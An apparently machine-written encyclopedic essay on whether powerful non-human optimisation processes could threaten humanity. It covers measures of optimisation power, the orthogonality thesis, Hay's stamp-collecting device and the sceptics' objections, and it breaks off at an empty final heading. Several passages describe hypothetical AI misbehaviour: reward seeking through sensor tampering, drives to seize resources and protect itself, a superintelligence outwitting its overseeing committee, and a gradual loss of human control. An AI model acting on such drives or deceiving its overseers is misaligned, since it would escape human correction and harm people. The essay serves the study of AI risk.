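# Unfriendly powerful optimisation processes: whether non-human optimisers can threaten human futures

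## What a powerful optimisation process is and what makes one unfriendly

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits spread through a population when they help their bearers leave descendants. Over billions of years it produced eyes, butterflies and cats. It has no mind, no foresight and no concern for the creatures it shapes. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence use it as the standard example of an *optimisation process*, which is anything, with or without a mind, that reliably steers its surroundings towards outcomes that rank high by some standard. Natural selection's standard is the number of gene copies that reach the next generation. Human beings are also optimisation processes on this definition, and some authors add markets, companies and AI systems. The dispute is over whether a non-human optimisation process, if it grew strong enough, could ruin or end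 the human future merely because human good played no part in its standard.

Biologists call what selection produces adaptation, which Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, equates with the appearance of design in the living world. The theologian William Paley took that appearance as evidence of a divine designer, but Darwin explained it without one. Eyes are a familiar example. Nilsson (2009), in *The evolution of eyes and visually guided behaviour*, identifies four innovations that arrived in order: efficient light-sensitive pigments, a screening pigment that lets a cell register where light comes from, folded membranes in the light-sensing cells, and optics that focus. Selection acted on eyes through what animals did with them, so each stage had to be useful when it appeared. A computer simulation of eye evolution, *What if eye...?* (2025), reproduces one obstacle to this process.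 Simulated animals with pinhole eyes stopped improving at a certain point because a smaller hole sharpens the image but lets in less light, a trade-off that a lens can get round.

*An Alien God* (2007), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and a founder of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), gives examples of evolution's lack of foresight and its indifference to suffering, and likens it to "water flowing downhill, and equally benevolent." The human retina sits back to front, with the nerves running across the light-sensitive cells and out through a blind spot. The fault stays because no single mutation can turn the cells round and rewire the nerves at once, and a half-turned retina would blind the animal. Ichneumon wasps paralyse caterpillars without numbing them, and the wasps' larvae then eat the caterpillars alive. Old elephants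 starve when their last teeth fall out. A painless death would not change how many descendants an elephant leaves, since it has finished breeding, so no gene for an easy death spreads.

The word "reliably" in the definition needs qualifying. *The inclusive fitness controversy* (2017), a paper on social evolution theory, expresses doubt that selection has a robust tendency to produce optimal organisms. How far selection improves them depends on how stable the environment is, how strongly chance shifts gene frequencies, and how the genes behind a trait are arranged. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* (2008), Yudkowsky similarly concedes that neither evolution nor human beings have fully consistent preferences, and that treating them as optimisation processes is an approximation.

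### Measuring optimisation power

Yudkowsky's 2008 essays *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power* propose a way to quantify the strength of an optimisation process. They illustrate the idea with a Toyota Corolla. Reassembling its parts at random would almost never produce a vehicle, and shuffling only the air conditioner's parts would usually produce a car without a working air conditioner. Arrangements at least as good as the Corolla are a tiny fraction of all possible arrangements, and its designers found one of them.

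The measure needs two inputs: a ranking of outcomes by the process's own preferences, and a way of counting outcomes. Count every outcome that ranks at least as high as the one the process reached. Divide by the number of all possible outcomes. The fraction is the chance that a random pick would have done as well. Then take minus the base-2 logarithm, which turns the fraction into bits:

optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one reached ÷ all outcomes)

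If there are eight possible outcomes and a process reaches the second best, two of the eight are at least that good, so the fraction is one quarter and the score is 2 bits. A result that only one outcome in 1,000 can match scores about 10 bits, and one in a million about 20. Each additional bit halves the fraction. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable, since the fractions for real artefacts are tiny. Yudkowsky notes that it would take far more than a trillion random reorderings of a book's letters to get a play as good as one of Shakespeare's.

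The formula uses the process's own ranking of outcomes, which need not resemble anyone else's. Optimisation power therefore measures how small a target a process can hit, but not whether anyone else would want it hit. Suppose a lake could end the year with any number of fish from 0 to 999, and each number counts as one outcome. A conservation society wants as many fish as possible and achieves 999. Only one outcome in 1,000 is that good by its ranking, so it scores about 10 bits. A saboteur who wants no fish poisons the lake and kills them all. That is the best of the 1,000 outcomes by the saboteur's ranking, so the saboteur also scores about 10 bits. By the society's ranking, all 1,000 outcomes are at least as good as the poisoned lake, so the same result scores zero bits.

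The number does support predicting an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. A person playing Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, can predict that it will win without being able to predict a single one of its moves. By contrast, nobody can say where the balls on a billiard table will stop without working out the collisions along the way. Yudkowsky suggests that the language of optimisation is useful when the end is easier to predict than the path.

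### Where the measure runs into trouble

The score depends on how many possible outcomes are counted. Someone asked to tear the lowest-numbered ticket off a roll scores about 10 bits for doing so if the roll holds 1,000 tickets and about 20 if it holds a million, though the action is the same. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of the proposals, therefore replaces the count with a default probability, which is the chance of a result at least this good if the process had done nothing. This helps only if somebody can say what the default is. A commenter on the review pointed out that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, and that working out the right default for each place is most of the problem one was trying to solve.

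Ranking alone ignores how much better one outcome is than another. In *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), the AI risk researcher Stuart Armstrong pointed out that an AI might find a solution ten thousand bits harder to reach than the human one but only slightly better, and that such an AI would be nothing to fear. The obvious fix is a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. But utilities have no natural zero or unit, so a sound measure must give the same answer when somebody adds a constant to every utility or doubles them all. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries two versions. The first measures every outcome from the worst one upwards, but adding a catastrophe that would never happen can make the score arbitrarily low. The second uses a result by the researcher John Wentworth that connects maximising utility with shortening descriptions, but its bits turn out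 to be units of utility, so doubling the scale doubles the score. The review describes the search for a measure as continuing.

Commenters on both of Yudkowsky's essays objected that the measure leaves out time, memory and the number of attempts, so the stupidest method, trying everything, often scores best. Armstrong answered that the measure scores only outcomes a system actually reaches. A system that needs a thousand years for its search but will be destroyed within one reaches nothing, so it scores nothing. This answer works for a particular machine with a particular budget but, as Armstrong accepted, not for a method considered in the abstract.

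Yudkowsky's own remedy is to divide optimisation power by the resources spent. He calls the result *intelligence*, meaning efficient optimisation across many kinds of task. By that measure evolution is stupid, because it takes hundreds of generations to do anything and millions of years to produce a complex new design, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. For anyone worried about harm, though, optimisation power itself is often more relevant, because a wasteful process can still reach a disastrous outcome.

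A related puzzle is how to attribute an outcome to a particular optimiser. One commenter asked how optimisation power differs from wealth, which also lets people bring about unlikely things. Another observed that the same engineer would build a far worse vehicle on a desert island than in a workshop with a junkyard and the internet. Yudkowsky replied that this was one reason he wrote of "optimization processes" rather than optimisers. No individual builds a nuclear power station, which is mostly the product of an economy and a history of science, with a good deal of extra effort concentrated at the end.

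The last difficulty, and probably the deepest, is that somebody has to know what the process prefers. Any particular sequence of thirty coin flips has about a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring, so a mind that wanted exactly that sequence would score 30 bits for it. With enough freedom in guessing preferences, we could count any event as strong optimisation. Yudkowsky's safeguard is to accept a description of what a system wants and how strong it is only if it lets someone describe later events more briefly than before, counting the length of the description itself. Describing an always-heads coin as wanting heads fails this test, because "it always lands heads" is shorter and predicts just as much. The test also rules out some real biology. When one gene variant displaces a second, the second displaces a third, and the third displaces the first, the population cycles among them, and calling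 this optimisation doesn't shorten the description.

People can sometimes detect optimisation without knowing its goal. Yudkowsky imagines finding alien machinery whose cables are flexible superconductors that work at high temperatures. An observer could recognise the cables as a superb way to carry electricity without knowing what the electricity was for.

So exact scores exist only for small, formal problems, and the literature has often used "optimisation power" more loosely than the formula allows. The forum post *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) reports an unsuccessful search for a clear definition in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which relies on the phrase. Later work has turned to related quantities. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) gives algorithms for calculating how goal-directed a system is, either against a known utility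 function or against a whole class of candidates. Dovetail, a research group that works on the mathematics of agents, treats the definition of optimisation as one of its core open problems and says the terminology "has not yet settled down".

### Flint's alternative: robustness instead of improbability

Alex Flint proposed a different test in *The ground of optimization* (2020). Flint defines an optimising system as a physical system that tends to move into a small set of target states from any starting point in a much larger set, and that keeps doing so when something disturbs it on the way. The larger set is called the *basin of attraction*, a term from dynamical systems. The definition does not require separating the thing that optimises from the thing it works on. For example, a building crew, their bricks and their blueprint make up one system. If someone knocks down a wall during the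 night, the crew rebuilds it in the morning.

Flint's smallest example is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess, 1.0, and calculates the slope of the function (x² − 2)² at that guess. The function is lowest where x² equals 2, so the program takes a small step downhill and repeats. If someone changes the current guess to 5 while the program is running, it still arrives at 1.41421. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after a change like that. But if the guess is changed to −5, the program settles on minus the square root of two, and if it is changed to 100, each correction overshoots by more than the last at the step size Flint uses. Flint makes the general point that an optimising system heads for its target only from within a limited range of states, called its basin.

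By this standard, a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is a weak optimising system, because a barrier in its path will stop it. If a robot has the task of getting the ball to the bottom, it will lift the ball over the barrier, so the combined system withstands far more kinds of interference. A satellite is not an optimising system, because a nudge sends it into a new orbit and nothing brings it back. A tree is an optimising system, even though it can't be divided into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised.

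Flint also asks how easily a system can be given a new target. Changing a few entries in the robot's memory would make it pursue a different target just as persistently. No microscopic change can redirect a ball in a valley this way. A tree is an intermediate case, because changing its leaf shape would require the same genetic edit in every cell.

The two definitions classify some cases differently. A program that solves x² = 2 by algebra in a single step hits as small a target as Flint's program does, but it has no intermediate steps that could be disturbed. The ball in the valley meets Flint's definition, but Yudkowsky's test of economy would exclude it because gravity already explains where the ball ends up. Flint's definition also covers many things unrelated to machines, such as a spreading infection, which requires different remedies from software. Still, robustness matters a great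 deal for safety in a way that improbability doesn't capture. A bad outcome that people can correct once they notice it is a much smaller problem than one a system restores whenever they correct it. The working definition at the start of this section takes its ranking from Yudkowsky and "reliably" from something like Flint's resistance to disturbance.

### The phrase and the argument over it

The longer phrase, "really powerful optimization process", is older than either definition. In a "Misleading terminology alert" in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a paper on what a safe superintelligence ought to aim at, Yudkowsky (2004) wrote that he would keep using "Artificial Intelligence", although "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. The community site LessWrong later gave the phrase its own wiki page, *Really powerful optimization process*. According to that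 page, "artificial intelligence" can carry human associations, and a machine with no feelings and no resemblance to a person could still, in theory, change the future drastically and in precise ways.

The substitution removes consciousness, malice and likeness to human beings from the discussion, leaving only the question of effects. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that if a machine's outputs lead to the destruction of everyone in the solar system, it is no comfort that the machine was merely mechanical and "not really intelligent". Natural selection lacks malice, but this did not help the caterpillars. Removing likeness to human beings also removes the expectation that a capable machine would have recognisable motives. "Powerful" here means able to change the future on a global scale. By Yudkowsky's account, a process without that ability can neither harm nor help humanity much.

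Some LessWrong readers objected to the new name. One complained that it assumes advanced AI would steer the world towards a fixed goal, which the people proposing the name had not yet shown. Another gave the example of a program that designs aircraft wings by running many trials in a fluid simulator and picking the best shape. The program optimises something within itself, but it has no model of the world outside the simulator and no tendency to act there. The commenter argued that describing it in the same words as a machine that rearranges the planet hides the step from one to the other.

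The reply was that naming a concept does not mean that anything fits it, and that "optimiser" covers many things that are harmless, not artificial, or not clearly intelligent. Humans are powerful optimisation processes too. This seems right as a defence of the definition. The best evidence is that the term also applies to trees, thermostats and conservation societies, so using it does not assume a catastrophe. However, the reply does not answer the objection about the wing program. That program may score a great many bits among the shapes it can choose from and have no influence on anything else, so a high score in one domain does not make a process powerful in the global sense. Anyone who argues from impressive optimisation in a laboratory to danger in the world has to show the connection separately.

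### Friendly and unfriendly, blunt and subtle

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) used "Friendly" as a technical term for an AI whose design makes it benevolent. An optimisation process is *friendly* if it reliably steers towards outcomes that are good for people. In an example from the 2004 paper, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, believing the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request without getting him the diamond. A friendly process would take account of what Fred really wants, perhaps just by telling him to look in box B.

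A process is *unfriendly* if its standard leaves out human good or gives it too little weight. In another example from the same paper, developers train an AI to make humans smile, but it acquires a goal that it could satisfy just as well by covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. The AI is unfriendly even though it doesn't dislike anyone. Unfriendliness in this sense is quite common and mostly harmless. A chess program's standard includes winning positions and nothing about people, but the program is harmless because it can only choose moves in a game.

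*Blunt* and *subtle* describe how harm arrives. A blunt threat is open and sudden, such as extinction or the seizure of resources that people need to live. Yudkowsky's example is an AI whose builders press a button to reward it whenever it pleases its users. It goes on to turn the solar system into storage for an ever-larger record of its own reward. A subtle threat is the loss of human control, or of most of what people value, without any single moment of attack. For example, firms and governments might hand over one decision after another to systems that do better on whatever is easy to measure. Each transfer would look sensible at the time, but after some decades nobody could take the decisions back.

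## The case that unfriendly optimisers are almost certainly possible

Unlike a chess program, a dangerous optimisation process would have to combine indifference to people with power on a global scale. Yudkowsky, Armstrong and Nick Bostrom have each defended parts of the case that such processes are almost certainly possible. Put together, it has four steps:

1. Strong optimisation processes already exist in nature. Natural selection produced the eye, and human beings produced the nuclear power station.
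2. Nothing marks human beings as the upper limit of optimisation power.
3. How capable an optimisation process is does not fix what it aims at.
4. So some possible optimisation processes are stronger than humanity and indifferent to it.

We can observe that strong natural optimisers exist, and the inference that stronger ones than humans are possible is well supported. The human brain evolved under constraints that have little to do with thinking well. It runs on roughly 20 watts, it has to fit through a birth canal, and its cells fire at most a few hundred times a second, while transistors switch billions of times a second. It would be an odd coincidence if the first species able to build computers were also the most capable optimiser that physics allows.

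However, this argument has a gap, because its conclusion concerns humanity, which is much stronger than any one person. A machine that matched a good engineer would not outdo an economy full of engineers. The usual answer is that software can run fast and in many copies, so a machine equal to one person could soon equal a large organisation. That is plausible, but it depends on the price of hardware and on what minds can do. Philosophers have mostly debated the claim that a system's capability does not determine its goal.

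### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012) named that claim the *orthogonality thesis* in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argues that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with nearly any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. For example, a brilliant machine could want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

"Intelligence" here means only skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. Bostrom illustrates the difference between this and full rationality with a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would accept agony next Tuesday to avoid a pinprick on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still be excellent at planning, which is what makes an agent effective.

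The orthogonality thesis has exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that could rewrite itself and strongly wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom adds that the thesis concerns logical possibility, so it does not imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligent machine whatever goal they chose.

The thesis has a precursor in David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, learning more facts could not by itself give a machine a new final goal. Bostrom argues that the thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong. A machine might have a standing desire strong enough to override any motivation that came from its beliefs. It might become extremely intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that motivate action. Or it might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds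 to a belief or a desire, and for this case Bostrom uses the neutral term "optimization process".

### Armstrong's narrower thesis

Bostrom mostly answers objections. Armstrong makes the positive argument in a 2013 paper, *General Purpose Intelligence*. He begins by conceding that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally, and one counterexample is an agent whose goal is to be much less efficient. He sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down. The remaining thesis is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal.

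Armstrong starts with purely theoretical agents, and the main example is AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal reward-seeker that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI acts, then receives an observation and a numerical reward, and then acts again. It treats every computer program that would have produced its experience so far as a possible description of the world. Shorter programs count for more, with a program n bits long getting a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. AIXI picks the action with the highest value, assuming it will also choose well later:

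value of an action = sum, over all programs that fit the past, of 2^−(length of program) × total reward that program predicts

Suppose only two programs fit AIXI's observations so far, one of 10 bits and one of 12. The shorter one has four times the weight. It predicts a reward of 1 for turning left and 0 for turning right, while the longer one predicts 0 for left and 3 for right. With these weights, left scores 4 × 1 = 4 and right scores 1 × 3 = 3, so AIXI turns left. The calculation is the same whatever the reward is for, so AIXI would pursue any measurable goal the reward was attached to.

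No computer can run AIXI, because AIXI would have to evaluate infinitely many programs, some of which never finish. Armstrong therefore imagines giving an AIXI-like agent the job of designing a machine that could exist in our world and that pursues some goal G. If the agent succeeds, an efficient physical agent with goal G is possible, even though its designer was imaginary. Anyone who denies that such agents are possible for every goal has to hold that, for some G, every designer would fail, including a highly motivated human society with a million years and vast resources.

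This challenges the sceptic's position but doesn't disprove it, and AIXI is a weaker basis for the argument than it looks. In 2015 Hutter and the AI researcher Jan Leike showed that AIXI's behaviour depends heavily on the programming language used to measure program length, and that every possible policy counts as optimal by one standard used in earlier optimality proofs. Armstrong's argument probably doesn't depend on the claim that AIXI is the best agent, since it mainly requires the search to be separable from the goal. AIXI also maximises a signal it receives, which may not match the state of the world it is supposed to track. An AIXI rewarded for feeding people might get more reward by tampering with the sensor that counts them. Armstrong mentions that measuring a goal raises subtle problems but leaves them aside.

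In the second stage, Armstrong assumes that people could build machines of human ability. If so, they could presumably build some with goals that humans have had, which range from those of saints to those of serial killers. They could also build machines with other goals by combining parts. Someone with a gun to their head will work hard at tasks they don't care about, without becoming any less intelligent. A program could reproduce this situation with a capable component whose goal is to keep running and a simple monitor that shuts that component down unless it makes progress on G. The whole system would then pursue G.

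Armstrong distinguishes two ways of denying the thesis at the third stage, which concerns machines beyond human ability. *Incompleteness* is the view that no superintelligence people could build could have goals from some large categories. *Convergence* is the much stronger view that all such machines would end up with one of a few goals. Armstrong answers both by imagining an "oracle", a superintelligent system that only answers questions. If an ordinary machine with goal G could query the oracle about the outcome of each available action, the pair would pursue G with superhuman skill. Anyone who rejects the thesis must therefore hold that no such oracle could exist, even though any superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its own actions.

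Armstrong also argues that a committee of human-level machines could keep a superintelligence working on G. He accepts that this argument fails if the superintelligence can trick any committee. People who expect a superintelligence to outwit all its overseers therefore cannot use it, though they can still use his oracle argument.

Armstrong's conclusion also became more cautious. An earlier draft, *General purpose intelligence*, claims that if people could build human-level AIs at all, they could build them with more or less any goal. In the published paper, Armstrong writes that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on the goal, and that the arguments do not prove the thesis for machines people could build. The weaker claim is enough here, because the case requires only one reachable combination of great power and indifference.

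### The stamp-collecting device

A thought experiment by the computer scientist Nick Hay, part of which appears on the Lifeboat Foundation's *Nick J. Hay, M.S.* page, describes a machine whose goal and search process are explicit. A stamp collector builds a device that will run for one year, connected to the internet. It contains a model of the universe that can simulate the effects of any data it sends. For every possible sequence of data, the device calculates how many stamps the collector would have at the end of the year. It then sends the sequence that would produce the most stamps.

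Suppose the device has only three options, with invented numbers for each. Sending nothing brings in no stamps, bidding on an auction site brings in 200, and releasing a virus that makes the world's printers print stamps brings in ten billion. The device releases the virus, and in Hay's story the world ends up full of stamps. The design contains no step at which the device considers the collector's intentions, and no number of stamps at which it stops. This answers an objection Hay anticipates, that the behaviour is stupid and a clever machine would realise what the collector had in mind or be content with 170,000 stamps.

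This machine illustrates the orthogonality thesis. Its goal could be changed from "count the stamps" to "count the people cured of malaria" without changing its model or its search, so it would be just as powerful. It also avoids AIXI's problem with sensors, because it counts stamps in the predicted world instead of maximising an incoming signal. However, somebody has to define a stamp inside a model of the entire universe.

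Nobody could build the device as described. A one-kilobyte message is 8,000 bits long, so there are 2^8,000 possible messages, or about 10^2,408, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Any physical machine would have to ignore nearly all its options and search only the promising ones. The training or design that guides this search could also affect what the machine ends up pursuing. Hay's device shows that great power and complete indifference are compatible, but it is poor evidence about machines that have to search selectively.

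### Why destruction may be easier than friendliness

Even if friendly and unfriendly powerful optimisers are both possible, one kind may be much easier to make. In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky lists three problems that builders of a friendly system must solve. They must keep its goal stable while it rewrites its own code. They must choose something good for it to do, and Yudkowsky proposes that it do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. And they must find a framework for specifying the goal that does not wipe out humanity by default. Yudkowsky calls this last problem "the hard part" and thinks the stability problem is relatively straightforward in theory.

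Building an optimiser that wipes out humanity requires none of these solutions. Builders could try designs until a few worked, without knowing why, and join them into something that improves itself. They could use directed evolution, which doesn't preserve a fixed goal. They could solve the stability problem but lock in a goal whose effects they didn't expect. They could also wait for computers to get cheaper, since more computing power makes blind search easier but, in Yudkowsky's view, "helps not at all" with friendliness.

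A project succeeds only if every stage goes well. If it had an 80% chance of solving each of three independent problems, it would solve all three only about 51% of the time. The numbers are invented, but the structure of the argument is Yudkowsky's. He compares such projects to revolutions that win power and then fail to be nice.

Natural selection gives the asymmetry some support. It has no foresight, yet it produced human beings, who use contraception and so plainly don't share the standard of reproductive success it selected for. Blind search can therefore produce a strong optimiser with a goal of its own. But Yudkowsky's two lists leave out the most common result of trial and error, which is a machine that doesn't work or isn't strong enough to matter. People using trial and error can also keep the designs that behave well and discard the rest. And the remark about computing power now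 looks too strong, since large language models interpret requests far better than small ones do, although interpreting a request correctly is different from having its fulfilment as a final goal.

### Whether the design of the machine matters

Hay's device, AIXI and an evolving program have very different internal designs. Holders of this view regard that as a strength, because they think the case does not depend on how a system is designed. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) extends the argument to neural networks, theorem provers, genetic algorithms and other designs, provided the system is powerful enough. It argues that such systems would tend to seek means to their goals, including resources and protection from harm, and concludes that a harmless-sounding goal does not make a machine harmless.

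Yudkowsky reached a similar position in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008). He argued that human minds occupy a tiny part of the space of possible minds, because all humans share a brain architecture. Possible AIs occupy a far larger part, and the space of optimisation processes, which includes natural selection, is larger still. Two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia, which both use ATP synthase to make fuel for their cells. Yudkowsky considers "What will AIs do?" a trick question because it treats AIs as a single kind of thing.

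The essay also makes a numerical argument. A trillion bits can specify about 2 to the trillionth power different minds. Each of those minds is another chance for a claim about all of them to be false, and for a claim about at least one of them to be true. The claim that a powerful, indifferent mind exists among them is of the second kind.

The numerical argument works only where nothing in logic or physics rules out the combination, and Armstrong's argument was meant to show that nothing does. For example, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, so searching through 2 to the trillionth power candidates would not find one. A commenter named Phil Goetz accepted that the space of minds is vast but rejected the petunia comparison. He pointed out that every English document contains the word "the", and this doesn't make *Hamlet* resemble a restaurant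 menu.

The two sources are also in tension. Omohundro generalises about all sufficiently powerful systems, while Yudkowsky warns against generalising about all minds, because some possible mind will be an exception. Bostrom's account of Omohundro's drives, as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", can reconcile them. On that reading, the claim that dangerous systems are possible does not depend on architecture, but any claim about how a particular neural network will behave is much more likely to.

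Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, restated the case in terms of modern AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers grow today's systems instead of designing them, and understand the training process but not the billions of numbers it produces. They also argue that training a system to behave well outwardly doesn't determine what it will pursue once it has more options. They draw a parallel with evolution, which gave humans a taste for sweetness that once led them to energy-rich food and now leads them to sweeteners with no calories. The book concludes that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. This is a prediction about what such methods would produce, and the four steps above do not establish it.

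### Whether a sufficiently intelligent system would become moral

Armstrong's paper argues against the common instinct that a smart enough AI would work out the right morality and everything would be fine. Some philosophers and computer scientists have argued for this view. Armstrong cites András Kornai, who builds on the philosopher Alan Gewirth's claim that, to be consistent, any agent must respect the freedom and well-being of other agents. Mark Waser has argued that certain moral systems are attractors, meaning that any AI with mild starting conditions would drift towards them.

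The objection assumes that moral truths exist, that intelligence is enough to discover them, and that discovering them changes what the discoverer wants. Bostrom grants the first assumption for the sake of argument and questions the other two. An agent could be superb at planning but lack whatever other faculty moral understanding requires. In his most quoted reply, Armstrong borrows an online commentator's question about how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

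A moral realist can fairly object that chess programs are narrow, while a machine able to take over the world would have to be a general reasoner. It would have to master mathematics, including truths that no experiment reveals, so it should also be able to recognise that suffering is bad. One reply is that mistakes in mathematics tend to lead to contradictions or failed predictions, but a consistent set of bad values need not lead to either. The stamp collector could be wrong about ethics and still collect just as many stamps. It could even predict perfectly what every moral philosopher would say, and it would use those predictions to get more stamps.

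Armstrong also argues that anyone who wanted a superintelligence with a particular goal, and suspected that such machines drift towards morality, would design against the drift. For the machines to converge on morality anyway, all these attempts would have to fail, for the vast majority of goals. If they failed because goals are hard to install, the machines would probably end up with more varied goals instead of agreeing on a good one.

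These replies do not refute moral realism, and they don't need to. The realist may well be right about some machines, perhaps including ones that learn by reasoning about values as people do. But to show that unfriendly optimisers are impossible, the objection has to hold for every powerful optimisation process, including those with no mechanism by which a moral conclusion could alter a choice. Even a moral machine might be unfriendly, since nobody has shown that the true morality, if there is one, would always put people first.

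### Whether such intelligence can be built at all

The other major objection is to Armstrong's assumption that a machine could equal human intelligence. Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that no machine ever will. They say that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can build a mathematical model of such a system that would run on a computer. The second edition (2025) keeps this argument.

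Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, base the formal part of their argument on *ergodicity*. A process is ergodic, roughly, if following one case for a long time gives the same averages as looking at many cases at once. They borrow a gamble as an example of a non-ergodic process. In each round, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. These factors average 1.05, so the mean wealth of a large crowd grows by 5% a round. But a win and a loss together multiply one player's wealth by 0.9, or about 0.949 per round, so nearly every player goes broke. They argue that human intelligence and its surroundings are also non-ergodic. Machine learning gives guarantees only when future cases come from the same distribution as the training data, and in their view this condition never holds.

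The weak point is the step from "not guaranteed" to "impossible". People also learn from a limited past and act in a changing world without guarantees. Natural selection does not model the future at all, yet it has produced organisms that cope with open environments. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) argues that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that current mathematics is inadequate, without ruling out other kinds of model. Smith came close to conceding this when he told the University at Buffalo, in *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), that overcoming the barriers would take a mathematical revolution greater than the invention of calculus. Rapaport also doubts that anyone needs a perfect model, since a self-driving car, for example, only has to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers.

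An earlier version of the argument is easier to test. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, reasoned that the behaviour found in human dialogue can't be modelled mathematically, so no program can implement such a model, and artificial general intelligence is therefore impossible. By 2026 AI systems hold long conversations on almost any subject. If that counts as modelling dialogue, the premise is false. If it doesn't count because the imitation is imperfect, the argument rules out only perfect imitation, which a dangerous optimiser doesn't need. Some scholars believe that the machines Alan Turing envisioned have already arrived, in an article quoted by Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

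Landgrebe and Smith reply that test scores exaggerate what these systems can do. OpenAI audited 138 problems from a popular programming test that a strong model had failed to solve consistently, and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found that leading models could reproduce some reference solutions from memory. When a harder test built to limit such leaks was released, leading models scored about 23% on it, while comparable models scored more than 70% on the older test. The leaks are a good reason to distrust the old scores, but the flawed problems support Landgrebe and Smith less, because some of them rejected correct solutions and so lowered models' scores. Leaked answers also cannot explain how AI systems in 2026 solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, because there were no answers to leak.

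In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claimed to prove that learning to predict human behaviour from examples is *intractable*, meaning that the computation required becomes infeasible as the problem gets larger. Their learner receives examples of situations and the human behaviour that followed, and has to find a program that predicts such behaviour better than chance. They argued that such a learner could also distinguish data that some short program predicts perfectly from data that no short program can predict much better than chance, a problem already known to be intractable.

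*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies the flaw in the proof, which assumes that the learner must handle data from practically any source. The conclusion is about human behaviour, which is highly structured. A chess player's moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. If the proof worked, it would also show that no machine can learn to tell bright images from dark ones, which machines learn to do easily. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human behaviour unlearnable. Even a repaired proof would cover only learning from examples of human behaviour, and natural selection produced human intelligence without such examples.

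Neither impossibility argument succeeds. Both are about machines that match human thinking, whereas a powerful optimiser only has to be effective. Landgrebe and Smith could still be right that machines will perform poorly in messy surroundings for a long time, which would affect when a dangerous system might arrive and what it could do.

The four steps support the conclusion that no known principle of logic, physics or mathematics prevents an optimisation process from being stronger than humanity and indifferent to it. "Almost certainly" describes confidence that such a process is possible. The argument includes no estimate of how likely anyone is to build one.

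## The case that possibility says little about what will be built

Many sceptics accept that an optimisation process could be both powerful and indifferent to people, but they deny that this is much evidence about which machines people will build. No manufacturer sells a car with its steering wheel in the boot, for example, although such a car is physically possible.

### Two readings of the orthogonality thesis

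Bostrom and Armstrong defended the weak reading of the orthogonality thesis, which is a claim about what can exist. On the strong reading, capability and goals are unrelated in practice, so we could infer nothing about a machine's goals from its intelligence. Only a tiny fraction of conceivable goals would leave room for human beings. If a machine's goal were drawn at random from the whole range, the machine would almost certainly be unfriendly.

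Neither Bostrom nor Armstrong argued for the strong reading, but their wording can easily suggest it. Statisticians often use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", and Bostrom pictured intelligence and goals as two perpendicular axes. Armstrong's phrase "extremely little constraint" could mean that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, or that a very intelligent agent is about equally likely to have any goal. His arguments support only the first claim.

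A more moderate claim, between these two readings, is that powerful AI systems have a substantial chance of turning out unfriendly. This is the claim that matters for policy, and it needs its own evidence, because showing that unfriendly systems can exist doesn't show how often people will build them. There are two reasons to expect that the systems people build will tend to be friendly. Almost all developers want systems that serve people, and if such systems are about as easy to build as any others, most systems will be of that kind. A machine may also be unable to model social behaviour well without acquiring some social motives. The first reason is probably the better one, but pessimists deny that friendly systems are about as easy to build as others. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to the views of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,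 holds that a superintelligent AI is very likely to pursue the wrong goals.

### Caplan's reply to Yudkowsky

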